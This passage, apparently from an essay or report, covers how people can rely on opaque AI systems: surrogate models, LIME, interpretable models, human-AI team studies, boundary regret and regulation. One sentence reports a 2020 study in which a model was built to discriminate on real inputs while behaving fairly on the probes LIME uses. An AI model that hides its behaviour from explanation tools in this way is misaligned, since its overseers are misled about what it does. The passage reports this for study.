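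A doctor who relies on a system's track record may also be unable to help a patient decide. Bjerring and Busch start from the ideal of patient-centered medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together. If a system recommends removing the larynx of a patient with throat cancer, its recommendation already reflects a trade-off between a longer life and the loss of his voice, and he might make that trade-off differently. A doctor who can tell him only that the system is usually right gives him no information for making that choice himself. Bjerring and Busch consider the objection that much of ordinary medicine is also opaque, but argue that the opacity of AI is different in many cases.

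The system could meet part of this objection by predicting, for each treatment, how long the patient is likely to live and whether he will be able to speak, instead of recommending one treatment. Doctors could check each kind of prediction against recorded outcomes, and the patient could decide how much each outcome matters to him. He would still not know why the system predicts a shorter life for him than for someone else with the same tumor.

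People affected by a decision may also want reasons so that they can challenge it. In IFFS's *AI’s inherent incomprehensibility is a unique flaw*, the researcher Emma Engström says that an accurate weather forecast may need no explanation, but that someone who is refused a loan needs one in order to accept the decision or appeal it. She also worries that if forecasters only fed data into a model, people might eventually forget how weather works, and a pattern the model had found would never be applied elsewhere. London could answer that people can rely on a record and still look for the reasons, as researchers did with aspirin until they found out how it works.

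### Fitting a readable model to the system

An operator may prefer a rough account of the system to none. The usual method is to fit a readable model, such as a short decision tree, to the system's outputs:

1. Collect many cases, either real or invented.
2. Run the system on them and record its answers.
3. Fit the readable model to those answers, ignoring the true outcomes.
4. Compare the two on new cases.

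Goldberg's imitations of clinical psychologists outperformed the psychologists themselves because they left out the noise, meaning the random inconsistency in their judgments. A program usually gives the same answer to the same input, so it has much less noise, and anything an imitation of it leaves out is more likely to be skill.

Two numbers measure the loss. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the readable model and the system agree. The share of the performance advantage that survives is

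(readable model's accuracy − experts' accuracy) / (system's accuracy − experts' accuracy)

These can be very different. Suppose an opaque alarm predicts which patients on a ward will get worse, and the ward has records of 1,000 patients:

| Breathing | Temperature | Patients | Alarm | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 800 | No | 20 |
| Normal | Low | 40 | Yes | 30 |
| Fast | Normal | 100 | Yes | 80 |
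| Fast | Low | 60 | Yes | 55 |

Suppose the alarm is right about 780 + 30 + 80 + 55 = 945 patients and the doctors were right about 920. The ward fits the simplest possible decision tree, one with a single question. Asking about temperature reproduces the alarm's answer for 900 patients and asking about breathing reproduces it for 960, so the fitting procedure picks breathing. The resulting rule, "sound the alarm if breathing is fast," has a fidelity of 96 percent.

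But the rule is right about only 780 + 10 + 80 + 55 = 925 patients. The alarm was right about 25 more patients than the doctors were, and the rule is right about only 5 more, so it loses four fifths of the alarm's advantage. The loss comes from the 40 patients who breathed normally but had a low temperature. Doctors presumably overlook such patients, and a fitting procedure that counts every case equally misses them too, because there are so few. Adding a second question to the rule would recover the whole advantage in this small example, but a real system may need thousands of questions.

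Some methods approximate the system only around a single case. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies x′ of the case, runs the system f on them, and looks for a simple formula g that minimizes

Σ w(x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²

The weight w(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original. The formula might show that, for this patient, a small change in breathing would matter more than a small change in temperature. The method can be fooled because the altered copies often look unlike any real case. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that discriminated by race on real people but not when its input looked artificial, and LIME's explanations reflected the nondiscriminatory behavior.

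The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining a system with a simpler, readable model at all. If the readable model always agreed with the system, nobody would need the system. If it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about the system in those cases and will mislead people who trust it. Engström similarly says it is unclear when the simpler model is relevant at all.

The readable model can still be useful for marking the cases where it differs from the alarm, even though both objections apply to using it as an explanation. The ward can find all of these cases by running the alarm and the rule side by side. In the example, they are the 40 patients with normal breathing and a low temperature, 30 of whom got worse. When the alarm goes off for a patient the rule doesn't flag, a nurse knows that the alarm is responding to something besides breathing and that she might have missed this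 patient.

### Using only systems that people can follow

Michie wanted designers to give up some performance, if necessary, to keep a machine's reasoning understandable to people. Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that they often don't have to. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses a secret formula and a questionnaire of more than 100 items. A program that searches for short lists of rules found one that was about as accurate on data from Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three.

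She also argues that such models should often exist, because for many data sets a large number of quite different models are almost equally accurate. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. She therefore proposes that nobody use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well.

The rule for defendants is short enough to print on a card, and a lawyer can notice if the court has the defendant's age wrong. But neither the rule nor COMPAS predicts arrests very well. Two models can easily perform equally well when the data contain little predictive information, so this tie is weaker evidence about tasks in which an opaque system is far ahead.

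In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and a neural network was the most accurate. They decided against using it on patients because one of the readable models had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and nobody could tell whether the network had learned the same thing. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that treated them as low-risk would have taken away the care that was saving them. Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor and for a few pairs of factors. Its AUC was about 0.86, slightly better than that of a random forest, a standard opaque method. Doctors could look at the curve for asthma, see what was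 wrong and correct it.

In that case, making the model understandable did not reduce its performance. It helped that each input, such as age or blood pressure, already meant something to a doctor. Much more performance is lost when the inputs are pixels, words or the squares of a chessboard. For years, the chess program Stockfish scored positions using rules its programmers had written. In 2020 they added a small neural network to score positions, and the new version won about ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. They have since removed the written rules.

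In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a language model that was understandable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced most of a small model's weights to be zero, so that each unit had few connections. They could then trace how the model performed some simple tasks. They estimate that such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same ability. Models trained to write checkable solutions have a different drawback, a loss of accuracy known as the legibility tax.

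People may be unable to follow a whole system even when they can read each part, as a chess master found with Quinlan's 177-node tree. Anyone who makes trade-offs for clarity should therefore test whether operators can predict what the system will do and catch its mistakes.

### Choosing among the four

The choice of a substitute for understanding depends mainly on whether anyone can check an answer before acting on it, how soon errors show, and whether they can be undone.

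| Decision | Can someone check first? | When do errors show? | Can they be undone? | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a proof | Yes | During the check | Yes | Checking |
| Forecasting tomorrow's weather | No | The next day | Often | Tested record |
| Granting a loan | No | After years, or never | Partly | Readable system |
| Replacing a knee | No | After months | No | Record from a trial |
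| Warning of a missile attack | Not in time | Within minutes | No | Readable system |

The system's reasons matter least when someone can check its answers. An operator can accept a checked proof from a system that is usually wrong, as long as she carefully reads the statement it proves.

If nobody can check the system's answers but errors show quickly and do little lasting harm, its track record is enough. A weather service gets a new result every day and will soon notice when the system gets worse.

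Loans are harder because a bank can see only one of the two kinds of error. It learns which borrowers fail to repay but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so its record will always be incomplete. The inputs are mostly things like income and past debts, and readable models tend to do well on these. With a readable model, the bank can also give a rejected applicant a true reason.

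A surgeon can't reverse a knee replacement, and no readable model is known to find what the network found in the X-rays. Researchers could test the network's score as London would test a new drug. They would randomly assign some patients to have the score count in the decision to operate, then compare their pain a year later with the other patients' pain. Until such a trial is done, the score is only a reason to examine the knee again.

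None of the options that leave a system's reasoning opaque is adequate for missile warnings. Real attacks are so rare that a system can't build up a record of recognizing them, there is no time for an independent check, and a mistaken response would be irreversible. An approximate account of the system's reasoning might fail in the unusual case that matters. Michie was right to insist that the people on duty be able to follow the system's reasoning in the minutes they have, even if the system performs worse.

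## What should the people who supervise the system be told about its performance?

In most of the medical and financial examples so far, a system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. How well she decides depends on whether she follows the advice in the right cases, which depends partly on what she knows about the system. Developers usually give her an overall accuracy figure, and they may add an explanation or a confidence level to each answer. Researchers have tested how this information affects people's decisions, and the results mostly give little reason to expect operators to catch the mistakes of a system that outperforms them.

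### How people use advice from a better system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

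The result depended heavily on whether the people or the system performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the system alone by 0.54 when the system was better. In one set of experiments, the system was right 73 percent of the time on two different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the system's help, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. At identifying birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the system. If so, operators whose system outperforms them will have difficulty picking out its errors.

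Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI for which AI agents found and read the studies. It covers 420 papers and shows the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. People can also improve on what they do alone by following a better system more often, without getting better at noticing when it is wrong.

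In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated how experts lose the benefit of good advice. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without a program's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the program never received. Before they began, the radiologists read how the program's developers had built it, saw figures for its accuracy and a comparison with other radiologists, looked at 50 example cases and passed a comprehension test. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

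The program was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18 percent closer to the program's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the program was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the program was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent, so they had useful information that the program lacked.

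Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes in how the radiologists revised their estimates. They gave the program's prediction too little weight, which alone would only have reduced its benefit. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose the odds of an infection are even before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a cloudy patch raises them to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If the program also reports 80 percent because of that patch, a radiologist who has already seen the patch learns nothing new from the report. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94 percent sure.

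The instructions had told the radiologists that the program used only the X-ray. Listing the system's inputs is evidently not enough. A description should probably also explain that the program's agreement about an image adds little to what the radiologist has already seen in it. The experiment did not test such a warning. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should leave most cases either to the program alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions.

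### Explanations and the system's mistakes

Operators most need a useful explanation when the system is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The clinicians saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of what the model responded to. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as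 low bone density.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with it.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a larger benefit. Still, most of the harm remained even though the maps showed the bias openly. Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is supposed to communicate. For example, a bright patch over the bones is informative only if the viewer asks why a pneumonia detector would use that area.

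Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw a model's predictions. It rose to 88.5 percent when they also saw heat maps, but this further increase was not significant.

Experience gives only partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very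 experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Hospitals may accidentally produce the same effect if they introduce a system by showing only its successes. A fairer demonstration would include some of its typical mistakes.

Written explanations seem more promising at first. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, some of them with a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But GPT-4 itself was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 percent when it didn't, so the radiologists may simply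 have received better diagnoses. Among cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. (Limiting the comparison in this way also discards many of the cases where the format could have mattered.)

A third group saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. Doctors make such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. But when the first diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists adopted it in 63 to 80 percent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 percent for those who saw only a single wrong diagnosis.

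Showing people a probability may help them recover from a system's errors more than giving them an explanation does, although the evidence is thin. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with an AI system's help. Those who saw the predicted probability recovered from 37.5 percent of the system's errors, compared with 16.2 percent for those who saw explanations from a language model. The differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

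The system could also show the separate judgments behind an answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with a system that combined a verdict based on photographs with one based on technical specifications. Some participants saw both verdicts and others saw only the combined one. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the two verdicts agreed. When participants saw the verdicts agree, they followed the advice more often, regardless of whether it was right. When they saw them disagree, their behavior didn't change. Ignoring disagreement did no harm in this experiment, because the advice was equally accurate either way, but participants were wrong to treat agreement as a sign that the advice was right. The paper recommends showing the separate verdicts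 only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

Experts do not always follow a score, however. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application, chosen at random from the scores of two similarly accurate models. The two scores differed for 73 percent of the applicants, but the officers saw only one. Among those applicants, displaying the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only about 4 percent of them were admitted, however, and the data still allow an effect of about one percentage point, or about a quarter of an applicant's chances.

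The university used the scores as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, and the officers also had recommendation letters that the models never received. Both facts may have kept the scores from swaying the officers. Admissions have no agreed right answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the officers also ignored something useful.

Quick feedback seems to help people more than most explanations do. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question, and within a few rounds they adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy. The paper points out that such feedback may be the exception, since the results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear. An employer could partly make up for the delay by having operators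 review old cases, deciding whether to follow the system before learning what happened.

### When the operator's own knowledge should change the decision

An operator may know something that the system doesn't, as the audit of emergency physicians found. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that consulting her is worthwhile only if what she knows could change which action is best.

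They measure that value with a quantity called boundary regret. Each action a earns a reward that depends on the true state of the world, for instance on whether the patient is infected. The system has a probability for each state and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The operator then gives her judgment, and the probabilities change to b′. Boundary regret is the expected loss from sticking with the system's original choice:

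BR = maxₐ (rₐ · b′) − r₀ · b′

Here rₐ lists the rewards of action a in each state, and r₀ lists those of the action the system chose. The product rₐ · b′ is the expected reward, the sum of each reward times its probability. If the original action is still the best one, the boundary regret is zero, however far the probabilities have moved. Shah and colleagues give a Lean-checked proof that the average boundary regret over everything the operator might say equals the value of consulting her.

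For example, suppose a program gives each of 1,000 patients a 40 percent chance of a lung infection, and the only choice is whether to treat. A doctor who examines them detects 80 percent of the infections and wrongly reports an infection in 20 percent of the uninfected patients. Her judgment is informative, because 320 of the 440 patients she reports as infected (73 percent) have an infection, compared with 80 of the 560 she calls clear (14 percent).

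If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each correct decision earns 1 point, and treating is the better choice when the chance of infection is above 50 percent. The program alone would treat nobody. When the doctor reports an infection, treating earns 0.727 points on average and not treating earns 0.273, so the boundary regret is 0.454. When she finds nothing, not treating is still the better choice, so the boundary regret is zero. She reports an infection in 44 percent of patients, so consulting her is worth 0.44 × 0.454 = 0.20 points per patient.

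Now suppose the treatment is dangerous, so that correctly leaving a patient untreated earns 5 points and correctly treating one earns 1. Treatment is then worthwhile only if the probability that the patient needs it is above 5/6, or 83 percent. The doctor's report raises that probability to 73 percent at most, so nothing she says can change the decision. The table adds the opposite case, in which correct treatment earns 5 points.

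| Costs | Treat above | Program's choice | What could change it | Value of asking her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally bad | 50% | Don't treat | She reports an infection | 0.20 |
| Needless treatment five times as bad | 83% | Don't treat | Nothing | 0 |
| Missed infection five times as bad | 17% | Treat | She finds no infection | 0.08 |

(The rows use different point scales, so 0.20 and 0.08 are not directly comparable.)

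Shah and colleagues found the same effect in real chest X-ray readings. They combined a standard program's predictions with the judgments of five radiologists on 500 images and five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. For each pair, they took the tenth of cases in which reader and program disagreed most strongly. They kept the readers' information the same and changed only how much each kind of mistake counted. When a missed disease and a false alarm counted equally, the reader's judgment had no decision value in 11.2 percent of these cases. The figure was 28.3 percent when a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, and 97.4 percent, averaged over the pairs, when a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed disease.

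The choice of cases matters when a hospital can have radiologists review only some of the program's answers. When false alarms and misses counted equally and there was time to review a tenth of the cases, choosing them by expected boundary regret raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. The simpler method of choosing the cases closest to the program's decision threshold raised it by 7.4 points. Choosing the cases where a radiologist would improve the prediction most, without considering the decision, raised it by only 4.6 points. When false alarms counted five times as much as misses, no method helped much.

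The numerical results are less certain than the theorem. Shah and colleagues counted an answer as correct if most of the other four radiologists agreed with it, and they had to estimate the probabilities. In simulations, a systematic error in those estimates could make about half of the cases with no decision value appear to have some. The method also assumes a fixed set of actions. If the doctor in the example could also order another scan, her report might justify the scan even though it doesn't justify treatment.

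In the emergency-room study, Alur and colleagues found that physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes among patients with the same risk score, both near the admission cutoff of 2 and at scores from 6 to 11. A physician's extra knowledge could easily change whether a patient near the cutoff should go home, but she would need much stronger evidence to safely discharge a patient with a score of 10. To judge how strong her evidence must be, an operator has to know both the system's probability for the case and the probability at which the recommended action changes.

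### What a description should contain

Operators need a description that helps them decide what to do with a particular answer. It should cover the following:

- The task and the comparison group. An advantage over generalists says little about specialists, and an advantage in naming a disease says little about choosing a treatment. The description should also name the decision that the system is supposed to improve.
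- The conditions tested. These include the kinds of cases, the equipment and the version of the system. The description should give separate results for the system alone and for people using it, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that the two can differ widely.
- The likely source of the advantage, and the evidence for it. An operator should respond differently to a system that is merely steadier than she is and to one that reads records she never sees.
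- What remains unexplained. A developer who has ruled out some shortcuts should list the ones still open, so that operators know which changes to watch for.
- Known failures, with examples. Operators can't learn to recognize typical mistakes from an overall error rate.
- When to intervene. This means the threshold for action, the facts that the system doesn't receive, and the changes that make its record out of date.

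*From Algorithm to Bedside* proposes seven questions that clinicians should ask about any AI tool, most of which overlap with this list. It adds the question of who is accountable when the tool fails. A hospital should answer that question before anyone uses the tool.

### A sample description

In October 2026 Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence*, which compares its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36 percent. A one-line version might read "more than twice as accurate as doctors." A hospital that was considering the system could instead give its doctors this:

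| Item | Description |
|---|---|
| Task | Naming the disease in a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. The scores do not cover examining a patient or choosing a treatment. |
| Comparison group | Generalist physicians with reference materials. An advantage over specialists does not follow. |
| Results | Very hard published cases: system 83%, physicians 36%. More typical emergency cases: system 80%, physicians 47%. |
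| Conditions tested | Simulated cases. The scores do not tell you how accurate you will be with the system's help, or how it will do with our patients. |
| Likely source of the advantage | Not established by these scores. The physicians could look things up, so a lack of textbook facts is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The system may order more useful tests, interpret the results better, or both. |
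| What remains unexplained | Why the system does as well on very hard cases as on typical ones. One possibility to rule out is that it met some of the published cases in training. |
| Known failures | It was wrong on 17% of the very hard cases and 20% of the emergency cases. We will add the diseases it misses most often after our own trial. |
| When to intervene | If you know a relevant fact that the system has not asked about, enter it and run the case again. If acting on a wrong diagnosis could do lasting harm, confirm it first. After a software update, do not rely on these scores until we have retested the system. |

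The one-line version is arithmetically correct, but it presents a result about particular doctors and cases as a claim about doctors in general. On the emergency cases, which are closer to everyday work, the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.7. A doctor who reads the one-line version may also assume that she will be right 83 percent of the time if she uses the system, but experiments suggest that people advised by a system that outperforms them usually do worse than the system alone.

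The hospital could fairly easily improve the entry on the source of the advantage. In this kind of test, each side sees only the results it asks for, so the system and the physicians may have had different information about the same patient. The hospital could give physicians the questions the system asked and the test results it received. If they then matched its accuracy, its advantage would lie in choosing what to ask. If they still fell short, the system would also be better at interpreting the answers.

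The hospital should test the description before relying on it. It could give some doctors the table and others the one-line version, then have both groups work through the same cases with the system, including some that the system gets wrong. The longer description is worth the reading time only if doctors who have read it follow fewer of the system's wrong diagnoses without rejecting more of its right ones.

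### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act covers much of this list. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that state its intended purpose, its level of accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Neither article requires the provider to report how the system compares with the people it advises, or where any advantage comes from.

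These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Aviation guidance deals more with the explanations people need while using the system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operations. Under its guidance, developers should fit operational explanations to the user's expertise and the time available, since a pilot with ten seconds to respond, for example, can't use an explanation that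 takes a minute to read.

In the United States, the rules for medical software depend partly on whether a clinician can check the reasons for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 law that excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software is exempt from device regulation if it meets all the law's conditions, and that the agency regulates the rest. The fourth condition is that the software lets health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

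According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet this condition, the software or its label state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. A doctor could use this information to judge whether the software suits her patient, but still not know why it gave a particular answer. The National Law Review reports that the agency also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. That is sensible, because access to the reasons doesn't help a doctor who has no time to review them.

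The condition is a reasonably good way to decide which software needs a regulator's review, since a system whose reasons nobody can state should have to pass one. It protects patients less well. Clinicians in Jabbour's trial could see that the biased models were responding to the wrong part of the X-ray, but the clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9 points. For AI systems that do count as devices, FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example of a model card (a short standard summary of a system) and an appendix on evaluating usability. A usability test could include deliberately wrong outputs and count how many of them clinicians catch.
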